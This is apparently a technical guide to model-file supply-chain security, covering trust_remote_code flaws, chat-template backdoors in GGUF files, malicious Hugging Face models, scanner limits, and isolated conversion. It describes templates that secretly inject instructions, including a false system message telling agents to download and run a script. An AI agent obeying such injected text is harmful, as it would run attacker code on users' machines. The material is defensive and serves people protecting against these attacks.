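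CERT/CC warns that Transformers might later run the saved file while loading a trusted model. Hugging Face disputes this because the file's path includes the commit hash of the repository it came from, so a different repository would not use the same path. CERT/CC describes no case in which the attack worked. This disagreement also explains why the published severity scores differ. Hugging Face gives 4.3 out of 10, while the US agency CISA gives 7.8, which assumes the attacker can run code.

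CERT/CC's note *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk prior to consent* (2026) originally gave a different range of versions and listed no fix. The 24 September revision replaces the original.

### Flaws in Diffusers

In Diffusers, a pipeline is the code that connects a model's parts. A repository can supply its own pipeline, and `trust_remote_code` is supposed to control whether that code runs. Before version 0.38.0, the library checked permission in the function that downloaded a repository, then chose and imported the pipeline in a later step. All three CVEs arose from differences between these steps.

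In CVE-2026-44827, the user had not asked for a custom pipeline, so that value was missing. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-41* explains that the permission check took the missing value to mean there was no custom code. A later step turned the same value into a file name and imported any file in the repository with that name. The model then loaded and worked normally, so the user had no reason to suspect anything.

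CVE-2026-45804 depended on timing. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2446* (2026) describes how Diffusers downloaded the configuration, checked it, and then downloaded the whole repository in a separate request. If the publisher added custom code between the two requests, the library imported code it had never checked. The attack failed if the user had given a commit hash or already had the files.

Zaban and Shani measured a gap of about 0.3 seconds, which makes an attack on one particular person impractical. Attacking anyone who happens to download a popular model is more feasible. If a model has 100,000 new downloads a day, spread evenly, that is about 1.16 per second, so on average 1.16 × 0.3 = 0.35 downloads are in the gap at any moment. An attacker who switched the repository from harmless to malicious would catch about one victim for every three switches. With 1,000 downloads a day, it would take almost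 300 switches to catch one.

CVE-2026-44513 covers three more ways around the check, which OSV's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026) lists:

- The user loaded a model from one repository and a pipeline from another. Diffusers looked for custom code only in the model's repository.
- The user loaded a model from a local folder and a pipeline from the Hub. Diffusers skipped the download function, so it also skipped the check.
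- The user loaded a local folder that contained custom code for part of the model. Diffusers skipped the check here too.

In the first two cases, the user had to name the repository with the malicious pipeline, but in the third, loading the folder was enough. Someone who downloaded a repository to inspect it before loading could therefore have had less protection than someone who loaded it directly from the Hub.

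### Checks in the wrong place

Mascellino (2026) points out in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* that the Diffusers flaws all arose because the library checked for permission at a different point from where it loaded the code. Much of what went wrong in Transformers fits the same description. In CVE-2026-4372, the permission check covered custom model classes but not the code that imported attention packages. In CVE-2026-80047, the library asked for permission only after it had saved the file.

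A similar flaw had affected PyTorch's `weights_only=True` setting (CVE-2025-32434). In each case, the user had chosen the safe setting, but the library loaded code by a route the setting did not cover.

A check works best in the function that imports the code, because every route has to pass through it. Diffusers 0.38.0 moved its check to the function that handles all custom modules, whether they come from the Hub or a local folder. This change stopped all three variants of CVE-2026-44513.

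Transformers has also had to extend its checks to local folders. SemanticDiff's *Require `trust_remote_code` to run a local-directory `custom_generate`* records a change to a function that previously trusted any local folder and ran its text-generation code without permission. A downloaded repository is a local folder too, so a stranger's code could run this way.

Leaving `trust_remote_code` off is still worthwhile, because it blocks the usual way a repository runs code. But these flaws appeared within a few months of each other in widely used libraries, so users should not rely on the setting alone when loading a stranger's model.

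### GGUF and chat templates

GGUF is a popular format for running language models on personal computers with programs such as llama.cpp, LM Studio and Ollama. It falls between a weight-only format and an executable one. A GGUF file contains tensors and metadata, and the runtime supplies the architecture from its own code. But the metadata usually includes a chat template, which is a small program.

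A language model reads one continuous piece of text, so the runtime uses a chat template to combine the messages of a conversation. The template marks who wrote each message and ends with a marker that prompts the model to reply. Most templates are written in Jinja2, a language with loops and conditions for generating text.

The runtime runs the template before every reply, which creates two risks. The template might escape its interpreter and run commands on the computer, or it might only change the text that the model reads.

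A chat template can escape to run arbitrary code only if the runtime has a defect. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) cites CVE-2024-34359, a flaw in llama-cpp-python, which ran Jinja2 templates without a sandbox. A sandbox blocks this kind of attack. Runtimes written in C++ usually have their own restricted interpreters, so a template has no Python to reach.

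A sandbox does not stop a template from adding text, because templates are designed to add text. For example, a template could add the instruction "answer in French" whenever a message contains the word "invoice". The user would see a French reply but not the instruction. An attacker can use the same mechanism to make a model give false answers or recommend a malicious website.

Fogel and colleagues tested such templates on 18 models and four runtimes. When a message contained the trigger phrase, the models' accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15% on average. Without the phrase, performance did not measurably change. The researchers added fewer than ten lines to each template and did not modify the weights, so a check of the weights would have found nothing. Hugging Face's automated scans did not flag the files.

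Language models in safetensors format carry the same risk as GGUF models because they also have chat templates, stored in a separate file such as `tokenizer_config.json` or `chat_template.jinja`. Someone who downloads only the weights avoids the template, but `from_pretrained` users normally download a tokenizer too, and the template comes with it.

### The November 2026 scan

At the start of 2026, there was no sign that anyone was using chat templates for attacks. In *Trust at Inference Time*, Hodgkinson examined templates from about 156,000 GGUF models on Hugging Face and found none that looked malicious. Hodgkinson reduced the set to roughly 50 distinct templates worth reading. Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct templates in April, so Hodgkinson may have missed some variety.

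In November, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reported a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, which found five malicious GGUF models with 2,428 downloads. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reported that 226,310 of the repositories contained GGUF files, so about one in 45,000 of those was malicious.

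The models came from two accounts, which used different methods:

| | Mir2k (two models) | timdedid (three models) |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes that only lay in the file | A Windows program after the last tensor | None |
| Text that influenced the model's output | An instruction to begin every reply with a command | An instruction to download and run a script, added when a message contained a common phrase |
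| What still had to happen | The user had to run the command | The user had to connect the model to an agent that could run commands, and the agent had to obey |

The program in the Mir2k files was a trojan that could steal passwords, record keystrokes and use the webcam. It could not start by itself, because a GGUF runtime reads only the parts of the file that the header describes. If the tensor data starts at byte 256 and the only tensor is the 24-byte table W, the model's data ends at byte 280. The runtime ignores any bytes after that, whereas a safetensors reader would reject a file with extra bytes at the end.

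The chat template included instructions for the model to start its replies with a line for PowerShell, the Windows command tool, that would extract the trojan hidden in the model file and run it. The trojan could run only if the user copied that line into PowerShell, which some people might do if they took it for a routine technical step. Loading the model or chatting with it did not infect the computer.

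The account added this instruction only on 26 November, after many people had downloaded the models. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) notes that earlier copies contain the trojan but not the instruction. The two models had 1,946 downloads in total by 27 November, and only the most recent of those downloads could have displayed the command.

The timdedid models required less action from the user. They targeted AI agents, programs that let a language model carry out tasks on a computer. Their template added a false system message instructing the agent to download a script and run it. The user can still refuse if the agent asks before each command, but if it runs commands automatically, an ordinary question could be enough to start the attack. *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026) reports that the script's contents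 are unknown.

Düzgün's title refers to more than 2,400 victims, but that figure is the number of downloads. One person can download a model several times, and many people who downloaded one would never have run the command or used an agent. The scan does not show how many computers the attackers infected.

The download count had reached 2,807 when Hugging Face removed the models on 29 November, according to 黃's *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*. On the same day, KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found that Ollama's website still offered one of the timdedid files. Its hash matched the one in Düzgün's analysis, so it was the same file under a different name. Anyone who had already downloaded one of the five models still had it on disk.

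## Inspecting a model file without loading it

A reviewer can examine a model file as plain data before any loader opens it. The reviewer first identifies the format, because each format needs a different tool, and can then list the contents and run a scanner. Inspection tools can also have defects, as the `onnx` package has had, so it is best to run current versions on a machine that holds nothing valuable.

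### Identifying the format

A file called `model.pt` could be a `torch.save` checkpoint, a TorchScript archive or something else. Trail of Bits' *Relishing new Fickling features for securing ML systems* (2024) lists eight formats that people call PyTorch files, four of which `torch.load` could read at the time. This short program prints a file's first nine bytes and, if the file is a ZIP archive, the size and name of each entry:

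```python
import sys, zipfile

with open(sys.argv[1], "rb") as f:
    start = f.read(9)
print(start.hex(" "))

if start[:4] == b"PK\x03\x04":
    with zipfile.ZipFile(sys.argv[1]) as archive:
        for item in archive.infolist():
            print(item.file_size, item.filename)
```

The output is usually enough to tell the main formats apart:

| Format | First bytes | Other marks |
|---|---|---|
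| `torch.save` checkpoint, PyTorch 1.6 and later | `50 4b 03 04` (ZIP) | `data.pkl`, usually a `data/` folder, and no `constants.pkl` |
| Older `torch.save` checkpoint | Usually `80` (pickle) | Several pickles in a row; the oldest files are tar archives |
| TorchScript | `50 4b 03 04` (ZIP) | `constants.pkl`, `data.pkl` and a `code/` folder |
| PT2 | `50 4b 03 04` (ZIP) | A file named `archive_format` that contains `pt2`, and JSON files in `models/` |
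| ONNX | No fixed signature, but often `08` | The file parses as an ONNX protobuf message with a graph |
| safetensors | Eight bytes of header length, then usually `7b`, the character `{` | A JSON header with `data_offsets` |
| GGUF | `47 47 55 46`, the letters GGUF | A version number, then metadata and tensors |

The 89-byte safetensors file from the earlier example starts with `39 00 00 00 00 00 00 00 7b`, because its header is 57 bytes long and 57 is 39 in hexadecimal. In PyTorch's ZIP archives, entry names normally start with a folder named after the file, so `data.pkl` in `weights.pt` appears as `weights/data.pkl`.

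PyTorch treats an archive as TorchScript if it has `constants.pkl` at the top level, regardless of the file extension. PyTorch's *Detect TorchScript archives in torch.load* added this check to `torch.load`.

Two programs can also interpret the same file differently. Python's ZIP test accepts a signature anywhere in a file, so PyTorch checks only the first four bytes, according to a comment in its source code. As with safetensors, someone can make a PyTorch file that is valid in two formats, harmless in one and backdoored in the other. Fickling, a pickle analysis tool from Trail of Bits, lists every PyTorch format that a file matches. An honest publisher has no reason to share a file that matches two unrelated formats, so a reviewer should reject any such file.

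### Listing the contents

Each format needs a reader that shows the contents without acting on them:

| Format | How to read it | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| TorchScript | Open the files in `code/` as text | `__setstate__` methods, and operators that read or write files |
| `torch.save` checkpoint | Disassemble `data.pkl` | Classes and functions that plain tensors do not need |
| PT2 | List the archive and read its JSON files | `.so` and `.cubin` files, custom objects, and weights stored as pickle |
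| ONNX | Parse the protobuf message without its external data | Operators from outside the standard set, `EPContext` nodes, and paths to other files |
| safetensors | Read the JSON header | Unexpected text in the metadata; then check any Python files beside the weights |
| GGUF | Read the header and metadata | The chat template, and extra bytes after the last tensor |

For an archive, it is safer to list the names before unpacking anything. A name that contains `..` could make a careless unpacking program write outside the chosen folder. The command `unzip -p counted.pt counted/code/__torch__.py` avoids the problem by printing a single entry to the screen. For the `counted.pt` example, the part that runs at load time would look roughly like this:

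```
  def __setstate__(self: __torch__.Counted,
    state: Tuple[int, bool]) -> NoneType:
    self.loads = torch.add((state)[0], 1)
    self.training = (state)[1]
    return None
```

Here the reviewer can see that loading the file adds 1 to a counter. In a larger model, the reviewer has to find every `__setstate__` method in `code/` and follow each function it calls. Legitimate models sometimes have such methods, but they rarely need to open a file by name. Listing every operator the code calls and looking up any that do more than calculate with tensors is safer than searching only for `save` and `from_file`, because other operators might also do harm. The `forward` method needs the same check because it runs at the first prediction.

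If a ZIP archive has no `code/` folder, the pickle is the main concern. Python's `pickletools` module lists the pickle's instructions without running them. PyTorch's `get_unsafe_globals_in_checkpoint` also disassembles the pickle. For the earlier examples, it should return an empty list for `weights.pt` and a list that includes `torch.nn.modules.linear.Linear` for `layer.pt`. The reviewer must then decide whether each listed name makes sense for the model. JFrog recommends extracting `data.pkl` and decompiling it into readable Python with Fickling. Its researchers consider automatically executed code in a model's pickle very likely to be malicious, because model developers rarely put legitimate set-up code there.

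PyTorch suggests calling `torch.load` under `FakeTensorMode` to see the tensors' shapes without allocating memory for their values. This method is less suitable for untrusted files because `torch.load` still carries out the pickle's instructions, and the reviewer depends on `weights_only=True` to restrict what those instructions can do.

For ONNX, the following program lists every operator and every reference to external data, including those inside nested graphs and functions:

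```python
import onnx

def walk(message):
    yield message
    for field, value in message.ListFields():
        if field.message_type is not None:
            parts = value if hasattr(value, "__len__") else [value]
            for part in parts:
                yield from walk(part)

model = onnx.load("folding.onnx", load_external_data=False)
for part in walk(model):
    if isinstance(part, onnx.NodeProto):
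        print("operator", repr(part.domain), part.op_type)
    elif isinstance(part, onnx.TensorProto):
        for entry in part.external_data:
            print("external", part.name, entry.key, entry.value)
# operator '' Add
# operator '' Add
```

With `load_external_data=False`, `onnx.load` reads an ONNX model without opening the external data files it refers to. Standard operators have an empty domain, so any other domain needs an explanation, although exporters and optimisers also add operators from `com.microsoft` and `ai.onnx.ml`, which ONNX Runtime includes. The `location` of each external data file should be a plain file name, without `..` or a leading slash, and the file should have come with the model.

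A reviewer who finds a compiled library (a `.so` or `.cubin` file) in a PT2 archive can't tell from the archive what it does, and a text reader is of little help. The practical choice is to ask the publisher for an uncompiled version. The archive may also contain PyTorch's optional sample inputs, which are separate `torch.save` files with their own pickles.

### How scanners work

Model scanners automate parts of this review. Most disassemble a pickle and check the functions it references against a list. They reject either the functions on the list (a denylist) or any function not on it (an allowlist).

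Hugging Face's scanner reads a pickle's imports with *pickletools* and highlights suspicious ones on the model's page. It also runs the antivirus program ClamAV on every file. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* notes that ClamAV does not cover pickle exploits and that the import scan is "not 100% foolproof". Picklescan and Protect AI's ModelScan also use denylists.

A denylist can't be complete, because any installed Python library might contain a function that an attacker could use. Trail of Bits tested this by uploading a malicious pickle to a test repository on Hugging Face, where the scanners did not detect it. Its own scanner, Fickling, therefore uses an allowlist. To build the list, the company examined 3,000 pickle files from top Hugging Face repositories and kept only the functions and classes that can't run code, read or change parts of other objects, fetch further Python objects,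 or start another unpickling (Trail of Bits, *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner*, 2025).

In Trail of Bits' own test, Fickling caught all the malicious files and correctly passed 99% of the clean ones. The company made the malicious files by inserting known kinds of attack into clean ones, so the test did not measure how well Fickling detects new techniques. An allowlist of names also can't detect a file that exploits a memory error in the program that reads it.

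JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) argues for denylists instead, if a research team keeps them up to date, because strict allowlists slow developers down and may tempt them to turn the protection off. JFrog sells a scanner that depends on such a team. Its argument has some merit for a company that handles thousands of models a day. For one file from a stranger, an allowlist is the better choice because a false alarm takes a few minutes to check.

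Other scanners load the model in a sandbox and record what it does. This can reveal behaviour that disassembly misses, but only if it occurs during the test. The scanner also has to run untrusted code, so the sandbox must isolate that code from the rest of the system.

### Which parts of a file each scanner reads

A scanner can examine a TorchScript archive and still miss its program. The tools' documentation shows large differences in coverage:

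| Tool | Documented coverage | TorchScript program in `code/` | ONNX graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picklescan | Pickles, including those in ZIP archives, and NumPy files | Not listed | Not listed |
| ModelScan | Pickle, Keras and TensorFlow SavedModel files | Not listed | Not listed |
| Fickling | Pickles; it also recognises TorchScript archives | Not listed | Not listed |
| Hugging Face's import scan | Imports in pickles | Not listed | Not listed |
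| ModelAudit | 44 scanners for models, archives and settings | Reports Python files in the archive and TorchScript operations | Checks custom operators, external paths and tensor sizes |
| Palo Alto Networks' scanner | A long list of formats | Looks for suspicious code in the Python files and the pickles | Listed as supported |

The entries for the pickle tools come from Protect AI's *ModelScan* and from the pages for Picklescan (*Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions*) and *Fickling* on PyPI, Python's public package index.

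A pickle scanner run on `counted.pt` would read `data.pkl` and `constants.pkl`. It would find the class name `__torch__.Counted` and the pair (0, True), but not the instruction that adds 1, which is in `code/__torch__.py`. If that instruction wrote to a file instead, the pickles and the scanner's result could stay the same. A clean result from a pickle scanner is therefore no evidence that the TorchScript code is safe.

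Promptfoo's *ModelAudit Scanners* describes broader checks, but a tool that reports the presence of Python files may not have determined what they do, and every normal TorchScript archive contains such files. Palo Alto Networks' *Understanding Model Threats* separates TorchScript models that contain a suspicious operator from those whose code the company's scanner has conclusively found to be malicious. A user who is warned only about a suspicious operator still has to read the code.

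Broader coverage also brings more false alarms. Promptfoo found that legitimate ONNX models with external data could trigger ModelAudit's path checks. ModelAudit also looks for backdoors in weights by flagging neurons whose weights differ sharply from those of other neurons in the same layer. This check is off by default for large language models, and it may miss a backdoor that training has spread across many weights.

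Users also need to check that the tool actually scanned the file. Picklescan returns exit code 0 if it finds no malware, 1 if it finds some, and 2 if the scan fails. ModelScan uses the same codes and adds 3 for a scan with no supported files. A script that rejects only code 1 would therefore accept a model that the scanner couldn't read. If a folder contains both a pickle and an ONNX file, ModelScan may return 0 after examining only the pickle, but its `--show-skipped` option lists the files it skipped. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, a file without a badge on the site may be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed.

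### Flaws in Picklescan

On 2 December 2025, JFrog described three flaws in Picklescan, each with a severity of 9.3 out of 10. In two of them, Picklescan stopped with an error on a malicious file that PyTorch would still load. In the third, it rated a dangerous import as merely suspicious.

JFrog reported the flaws on 29 June, and Picklescan's developer fixed them in version 0.0.31 on 2 September. At least one flaw was public well before JFrog's article, since NVD's *CVE-2025-10155* (2025) appeared on 17 September. Anyone still using a version older than 0.0.31 should upgrade.

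The first two flaws show why a scanner has to read a file the same way the loader does. This is hard to guarantee because the two programs have different developers and PyTorch changes often. JFrog advises removing a model if its scan fails for any reason, which would have protected users from both flaws even before the update.

### What PickleBall's evaluation found

PickleBall, from Kellas and colleagues, replaces the single allowlist with one for each machine-learning library. It analyses the library's source code to find which classes its models contain and which functions are needed to rebuild them. When a user loads a model, PickleBall permits only those classes and functions. If the model refers to anything else, PickleBall substitutes an inert placeholder and stops the program only if it tries to use the placeholder.

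The researchers wanted to replace PyTorch's restricted unpickler for models that it can't load. In March 2025, 44.9% of popular Hugging Face repositories contained pickle files, and 21% had models only in that format. Of the 1,500 most popular pickle-only repositories, the researchers managed to analyse 1,426. In 219 of these (15.4%), at least one model needed a function or class that the unpickler forbids by default. This percentage covers only repositories without an alternative format, although the paper's abstract applies it to all popular pickle models.

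They then compared four tools on 252 harmless models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones, some real and some synthetic:

| Tool | Method | Malicious models caught or blocked (of 84) | Harmless models flagged or blocked (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Denylist, without loading | 75 | 16 |
| ModelTracer | Denylist, while loading | 44 | 0 |
| PyTorch's restricted unpickler | One allowlist | 84 | 95 |
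| PickleBall | An allowlist for each library | 84 | 51 |

(One sentence in the paper gives ModelScan no false alarms, but the results table and another sentence give 16.)

PickleBall loaded 201 harmless models (79.8%), while PyTorch's unpickler loaded 157 (62.3%). The 95 models that PyTorch's unpickler blocked all came from four libraries. PickleBall loaded 46 of those 95, but only 15 of the 51 from YOLOv11, a popular image-recognition library. PyTorch's unpickler loaded every model from the other twelve libraries, so users of those models would gain nothing from PickleBall in this test.

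ModelScan missed nine malicious models, five of which used functions that were not on its list of unsafe functions. ModelTracer, from Casey and colleagues, monitors four kinds of request to the operating system, such as starting a program or opening a network connection. It missed 40 models, including some that read or wrote files, because it did not flag file access as suspicious. A malicious TorchScript program would do its damage by reading or writing files.

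The two allowlist tools got perfect scores on a test that did not include files that corrupt memory. PyTorch's unpickler was vulnerable to such files until version 2.10.0. Kellas and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker might combine permitted functions to do harm, although they knew of no such attack.

These error rates can show roughly what a scanner's result is worth. Suppose that one model in 7,700 is malicious, the rate that Zhao and colleagues found on Hugging Face in 2024, and that ModelScan performs as it did in the test. Out of a million models, about 130 would be malicious:

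| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 116 | 14 |
| Harmless | About 63,500 | About 936,400 |

Only about one flagged model in 550 would be malicious, so a warning is a reason to investigate, not proof of an attack. About one unflagged model in 67,000 would be malicious, but that figure is low mostly because malicious models are rare in general. It would not apply to a file that a stranger sent to a particular company. An attacker can also run a public scanner on a file and keep changing the file until the scanner no longer flags it.

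### Malicious models on public hubs

Large scans of Hugging Face give very different totals because they count different things:

| Scan | What it covered | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, 2024 | More than 705,000 models and 176,000 datasets | 91 malicious models and 9 malicious dataset scripts |
| Protect AI, up to 1 April 2025 | 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories | 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models |

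If each of Protect AI's 51,700 models came from a different repository, about 3.7% of repositories had a flagged issue, almost 300 times the rate of malicious models in the 2024 study. This does not mean that attacks became 300 times as common, because Protect AI's total includes many harmless models. According to *4M Models Scanned*, the company flags anything that could run code, whatever its purpose. Hugging Face's scanner has also warned about a harmless model, one from the flair language library with over a million downloads. Kellas and colleagues had to read the library's source code to establish that the model was harmless.

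Zhao and colleagues looked for actual malicious behaviour, which makes their count a better estimate of attacks. But their detector examined only pickle-type files and Keras HDF5 models, so their results don't measure how often attackers use TorchScript or ONNX. The detector would not have examined the five malicious models in the November 2026 scan either, because they were GGUF files.

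## Accepting, converting and isolating a model from an unknown source

Suppose an unknown publisher offers a team a TorchScript file, `detector.pt`, containing an image detector, a model that finds objects in photographs and draws a box around each one. The detector has 60 million parameters (learned numbers) of four bytes each, so its weights take up about 240 MB. Loading the file would run any `__setstate__` methods that apply to its objects, and a clean scan would not rule out a harmful method.

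The team should try these options in order:

1. Ask the publisher for a weight-only file, with the source code separate.
2. Extract the tensors from the archive without running its program.
3. Load the file in isolation, convert it, and keep only the converted weights.
4. Run the original in isolation for as long as the team uses it.

The order matters because the team runs the publisher's program only if it gets as far as step 3.

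### Asking for different files

A publisher who still has the Python model can save its weights as safetensors in a few minutes. PyTorch's security policy recommends distributing weights and Python code separately. If a trusted library already includes the detector's design, the team needs only the weights. Otherwise it also needs the publisher's model code, which someone has to read before Python imports it.

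Safetensors does not protect against defects in the software that uses the tensors. SecWest's *AI Security at Scale*, the summary of a 2026 talk, describes model files that load normally and then cause memory errors, because nobody checked whether their fields, each valid on its own, were consistent with each other. The team should therefore use current versions of its software even for a weight-only file.

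A refusal does not prove bad intent. The publisher may have lost the original code or want to keep it private.

### Extracting the tensors without running the program

PyTorch has a small pickle reader, `show_pickle`, that can safely read the tensor records in a TorchScript archive's `data.pkl`. In the source code of version 2.6, as Debian distributes it, this reader replaces every class and function that the pickle names with an inert placeholder. When the pickle calls a placeholder, the placeholder only stores the arguments. For the table W from the linear layer, they include:

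```
storage    FloatStorage, file "0", 6 numbers
offset     0
shape      (2, 3)
stride     (3, 1)
```

The stride gives the number of positions to move for one step in each direction, here three for the next row and one for the next column. This is enough to rebuild the tensor:

```python
import math, sys, zipfile
import numpy as np
from safetensors.numpy import save_file
from torch.utils.show_pickle import DumpUnpickler, FakeObject

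TYPES = {"FloatStorage": "<f4", "LongStorage": "<i8"}
archive = zipfile.ZipFile(sys.argv[1])
root = archive.namelist()[0].split("/")[0]
with archive.open(f"{root}/data.pkl") as f:
    model = DumpUnpickler(f).load()

tensors = {}

def collect(item, name=""):
    if isinstance(item, FakeObject) and item.name == "_rebuild_tensor_v2":
        storage, start, shape, stride = item.args[:4]
        _, kind, key, _, _ = storage.args[0]
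        if stride != tuple(math.prod(shape[i + 1:]) for i in range(len(shape))):
            raise ValueError(f"{name} has an unusual layout")
        numbers = np.frombuffer(archive.read(f"{root}/data/{key}"), TYPES[kind.name])
        tensors[name] = numbers[start:start + math.prod(shape)].reshape(shape)
    elif isinstance(item, FakeObject):
        collect(item.state, name)
    elif isinstance(item, dict):
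        for key, value in item.items():
            collect(value, f"{name}.{key}".lstrip("."))

collect(model)
save_file(tensors, "extracted.safetensors")
print(len(tensors), sum(t.nbytes for t in tensors.values()))
```

The program never calls `torch.jit.load`, so no code from the archive runs. If a record specifies more numbers than its file contains, `reshape` stops with an error. A hostile ZIP entry could still expand to an enormous size, so the program needs a memory limit.

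The program can also miss tensors. Some developers "freeze" a TorchScript model before publishing it, which turns its weights into constants outside `data.pkl`. A class with its own `__getstate__` method may store its tensors in a form the program skips. In either case, the final total would fall well short of 240 million bytes.

PyTorch's own inspection tool, *model_dump*, is a worse choice for a file from an unknown source. It does not load the model, and it reads `data.pkl` and `constants.pkl` with the placeholder reader. But in version 2.6 it opens the `.debug_pkl` files beside the program text with Python's ordinary pickle reader. An attacker can replace those files, so inspecting the archive could run the attacker's code. PyTorch has deprecated the tool.

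The extracted weights still need an architecture. The class names and program text in `code/` often reveal a standard design. If they don't, a developer can read the text and rewrite the calculation in Python. Rewriting also removes any backdoor in the original program's logic, provided the developer understands each step.

### Why conversion runs the file

An ordinary converter loads the model into memory and then saves it in the new format. For the detector, the core of the script would be:

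```python
model = torch.jit.load("/in/detector.pt", map_location="cpu")   # the file's code runs here
weights = {k: v.detach().clone().contiguous() for k, v in model.state_dict().items()}
save_file(weights, "/out/detector.safetensors")
```

The script runs the unsafe file before it writes the safe one. Hugging Face's script for PyTorch pickles does the same. Its warning directs users to a hosted conversion service for untrusted files, but just pressing Enter continues the conversion.

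A hosted service moves the danger to another machine. In the 2023 audit, Trail of Bits could not rate the severity of this problem because the consultants did not know whether Hugging Face was running the script on its own site. It was. HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* shows what was wrong with the environment in early 2024, and each weakness corresponds to something a safe one needs:

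| What a converter needs | What HiddenLayer found | What could have happened |
|---|---|---|
| No credentials | The service's access token was in its environment | An attacker could have proposed changes to any repository in the name of Hugging Face's bot |
| No network | The service could contact outside servers | An attacker could have sent the token away |
| A new machine for each model | In HiddenLayer's own imitation of the service, changes survived from one request to the next | One malicious model could have altered the models that other people converted later |
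| Checks on a separate machine | The loaded model could disable the script's file-size check | The service could have approved a bad result |

HiddenLayer did not take the real token. The bot had made 42,657 contributions by then, so a false one would not have looked unusual.

A read-only system adds protection against changes to the installed libraries. NVIDIA's *Security Considerations* for its Model Optimizer, a tool that loads and transforms models, also recommends limits on file size and running time. With Docker, a common program for running containers, the team could start the conversion like this:

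```
docker run --rm --network none --read-only --tmpfs /tmp \
  --user 65534:65534 --cap-drop ALL --security-opt no-new-privileges \
  --memory 4g --pids-limit 128 \
  -v "$PWD/in:/in:ro" -v "$PWD/out:/out" \
  our-converter python /app/convert.py
```

The container has no network, runs as a user without special permissions, and can write only to `/out` and a temporary folder. The team should run the container in a virtual machine, copy out only the safetensors file, and then delete the virtual machine. Conversion needs no graphics card, because a 240 MB model fits easily in ordinary memory.

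Code in `detector.pt` can still write false weights to `/out`. This gives the publisher little extra power, since the publisher also chose the original weights.

### Checking the converted detector

Hugging Face's conversion script has three checks, two of them weak. The first compares file sizes but stops the script only if the new file is more than 1% larger, so a file missing half its tensors would pass. The second compares each saved tensor with the one in memory, which is a good test. The third compares the outputs of two models, but it creates both with the same call on the same folder, so it appears to compare the converted model with itself.

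On a clean machine, the team should first compare the tensors' names and shapes with those in the trusted or rewritten architecture. PyTorch's `load_state_dict` does this by default and reports any missing, unexpected or wrongly shaped tensors.

The team can then count the bytes exactly. The parameters should take up 240,000,000 bytes, but a state dict also stores values that are not parameters. A batch-normalisation layer, for example, keeps a running mean and variance for each channel and an eight-byte counter. If the detector had 100 such layers with 256 channels each, these values would add 100 × (2 × 256 × 4 + 8) = 205,600 bytes, for a total of 240,205,600 bytes.

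The size of the original file is a poor guide to this total. In an example from PyTorch's documentation, saving a five-number slice of a 999-number tensor with `torch.save` stores all 999 numbers, because the slice and the full tensor share the same memory.

The last check compares outputs. In the isolated machine, the team runs the original on perhaps 100 photographs and saves the results as plain numbers. It then runs the converted detector on the same photographs elsewhere. PyTorch's `assert_close` function accepts a difference of up to

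|new − old| ≤ a + r × |old|

where, for 32-bit floats, a is 0.00001 and r is 0.0000013 by default. If the original puts the edge of a box at pixel 350, the new value may differ by at most 0.00001 + 0.0000013 × 350 = 0.000465 pixels. Different processors round differently, so the team may need a looser limit, such as 0.01 pixels for positions and 0.0001 for confidence scores. It should choose the limit before it sees the results.

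A detector usually discards boxes whose score is below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a harmless change from 0.50001 to 0.49999 removes a box. The team should therefore compare the scores and positions before applying the threshold. It should also use real photographs, because random noise, which Hugging Face's script uses, may produce no confident detections.

Matching outputs are evidence that the conversion preserved the model. If the original weights have a backdoor, the converted weights have it too.

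### What containers and virtual machines contain

A container gives a program its own view of the files, network and other processes, but the program still uses the host's kernel, the core of the operating system. A defect in that kernel can let code escape to the host. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker who controls the virtual machine must also break through the hypervisor, the software that separates it from the host. A virtual machine is therefore the better way to isolate code from an unknown source.

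Neither protects anything the team deliberately shares with the model. If the team mounts a home folder in the container or supplies a cloud password, the model's code can use it without escaping the container.

Giving a container access to a graphics card weakens its isolation further, because code inside the container can send requests to the host's graphics driver. The software that connects the container to the card is another target. *Breaking AI Inference Systems*, a Black Hat Europe talk by Ventuzelo and Benazzouz, describes how NVIDIA's Container Toolkit runs some of its code with full administrator permissions. A flaw in the toolkit, CVE-2025-23266, let a container take over the host. The demonstration used a crafted container image, not a model file, so the team should build its own image instead of accepting one from the publisher.

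A virtual machine with a graphics card to itself runs its own copy of the driver instead of sharing the host's. If the detector is fast enough on a CPU, it can run there without a graphics driver.

### Running the original permanently

If the team can't rebuild the architecture, it has to keep `detector.pt` and isolate it permanently. The `forward` method runs on every photograph, so the file could still cause harm after a few days without incident.

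The detector can run in a virtual machine that receives a photograph and returns a list of boxes. The machine needs no outgoing connections or credentials. The program that receives the list should accept only a limited number of boxes, each with four finite coordinates, a score and a known label.

The photographs are still exposed to the model, and PyTorch advises against giving sensitive data to an untrusted model even in a sandbox. TorchScript can read and write files, so a malicious detector could save details from one customer's photograph and encode them in the bounding boxes it returns to another. Restarting from a clean copy between customers would prevent this but might be too slow for a busy service.

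Model-serving software does not provide this isolation automatically. PyTorch's TorchServe, for example, can run Python code contained in a model archive, and its documentation warns that a container "does not guarantee isolation" if the archive is untrusted. By default, TorchServe accepts models from any web address. PyTorch no longer maintains TorchServe or fixes its security flaws, so it is a poor choice for serving untrusted models.

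### Serving an ONNX version

The publisher might offer an ONNX export instead. This is much safer than TorchScript if the server follows a few rules:

- Accept only the standard operator domain, and `ai.onnx.ml` if the model needs it. A model may also define functions under other domain names, which are acceptable if the functions use only permitted operators.
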